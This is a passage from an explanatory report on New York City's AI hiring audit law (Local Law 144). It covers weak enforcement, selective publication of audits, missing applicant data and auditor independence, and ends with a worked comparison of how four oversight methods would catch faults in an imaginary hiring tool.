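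The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem in 32 published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

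The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also did not consult the city's technology office when deciding whether an employer might have broken the law. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

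Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement should help with missing or defective audits, but not with low ratios.

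The law may have had some effect without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using AI hiring software altogether. One company that replied to the student survey also said it didn't use the software for jobs in the city. It's unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who took over could be fairer or more biased than the software, and nobody has to audit them.

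### Why a published ratio may change nothing

Legislators hoped that publishing the results would let applicants avoid biased employers and push companies towards fairer software. But applicants have to find the audit first, and the students often failed to, even after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. An applicant who found a ratio of 0.73 would also need to know how women fare when people choose the candidates, a figure the law doesn't require.

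Employers with bad results have good reason not to publish them, since a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a lawsuit, and the fine for not publishing may cost less than the suit. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The risk from federal regulators has probably fallen since April 2025, when President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

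Selective publication could explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the student survey were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. If ten audits each contained 20 ratios, one of them below 0.8, all ten audits would have a low ratio, but only 5% of the ratios would be low.

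Missing data make even a good ratio hard to trust. Suppose software advances 120 of 400 men and 81 of 300 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 81 ÷ 400, or about 20%, and the ratio would fall to 0.68.

That worst case is unlikely, but 83% of the audits in the larger collection lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate a worst case, 70% could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was still 28%.

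The data may not come from the employer. The law lets an auditor pool records from several companies that use the same software, although each company may set a different pass mark. When there are too few real records, auditors can use test data. In one case they generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratio contained no information about the software.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required employers to tell people when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A company there can't satisfy the law by publishing a bad ratio. But without a mandatory audit, discrimination may be harder to discover, so a stronger law would combine New York's audit requirement with a ban like Illinois's.

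### Who pays the auditor

A company being audited normally chooses and pays its auditor, much as a drug company can choose an independent board to review its study. Local Law 144 requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the software, but they can still want to be rehired the next year. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people working with the law, and many said they had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold advice or software, which could bring in more money than the audit.

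American law bars accountants from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. Some interviewees wanted a similar separation for AI, while others argued that working closely with clients improved the data and therefore the audit. Working closely may improve the data, but an auditor who has helped a client improve its software is poorly placed to report that the software is still biased.

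The law makes it easy for an auditor to be lenient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows of data that "would give stellar results", but said they would never do so. Honest auditors also had trouble, because the law puts no duty on the vendors that hold much of the data.

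One auditor in the larger collection declared whether software had "passed" its tests, even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed any software. This could be because the software was good, the auditing was lenient, or clients were unwilling to publish failures.

An experiment on pollution in India suggests that changing how auditors get paid can make audits more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely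 that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment introduced several changes together, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. The plants also had to meet a legal limit, and the regulator could punish those that didn't. If auditors of hiring software were more honest, the published ratios would be more accurate, but employers would have less reason to act on them than the plants did as long as New York City sets no limit.

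### One faulty hiring tool, four checks

The delivery company's software, which advanced men and women at rates of 30% and 22%, can also show what each method would find. It combines a score for the applicant's CV with a score for a timed online exercise. Recruiters see every applicant's score and can open any file. The software has five faults:

- It deducts points for gaps in employment, which is the main reason it advances fewer women.
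- It can't read CVs laid out in two columns, and treats these applicants as having no experience.
- Its timed exercise doesn't work with the screen readers that many blind people use.
- It predicts who will stay with the company longest, not who will do the job well.
- Eight months after launch, an update makes it ignore foreign qualifications.

| Fault | Checklist | Local Law 144 audit | Ethics committee | Human reviewer |
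|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gaps | If it requires a comparison of men and women | Yes, as a low ratio | If someone asks how it treats career breaks | May help individuals but miss the pattern |
| Two-column CVs | If it requires tests with different layouts | No, if all groups use them equally | Unlikely | Yes, by opening rejected CVs |
| Screen readers | If it requires an accessibility test | No, since disability is outside the audit | If a member knows about accessibility | Probably only after a complaint |
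| Wrong prediction | If it requires evidence about job performance | No | Good chance | Unlikely |
| Faulty update | If staff repeat it after every update | Perhaps, at the next yearly audit | Only during follow-up | Yes, by reading affected CVs |

The checklist could catch all five faults, but only if its designer thought of them and staff ran the tests. "Try the same CV in five layouts and record the scores" is a much better item than "Have you considered data quality?" because a colleague can repeat the test. The person completing the list may also be under pressure to launch on time.

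The audit gives the best evidence about women, because a recruiter who reads a few files a day would probably not notice a difference of eight percentage points. But the required calculations reveal little about the other faults. If two-column CVs were equally common in every group, the software could reject everyone who used one without changing any impact ratio. A broader audit could easily find this fault by submitting 200 pairs of CVs with the same content in different layouts.

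Timing limits the audit too. If it takes place just before launch and again a year later, the faulty update would run for four months before the second audit. With 50 affected applicants a month, 200 people would lose credit for their qualifications. Even then, the yearly figures might not reveal the problem, because eight months of normal results would dilute those from the four faulty months.

An ethics committee is the most likely to ask whether the software should predict how long people stay, and it could ask this when reviewing the plan, before anyone has lost a job because of the prediction. Members would be much less likely to discover the two-column problem by reading documents, and they would need the right expertise to ask about screen readers. Many committees have struggled to judge whether an algorithm is valid, so they might even miss that the software predicts the wrong thing.

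The recruiter could find the two-column problem by opening rejected files. If it affected 5% of rejected applicants, a recruiter who opened 30 rejected files at random would have about a 79% chance of seeing at least one affected file (1 − 0.95³⁰). Many managers seem to open only the highest-scoring files, where they would probably see none.

Finding a fault is also different from having to fix it. The recruiter could reinstate an applicant whose CV the software misread, but would need someone else to repair the software. A committee with real powers could refuse to let the company launch the software, while the auditor could only report the ratio of 0.73.
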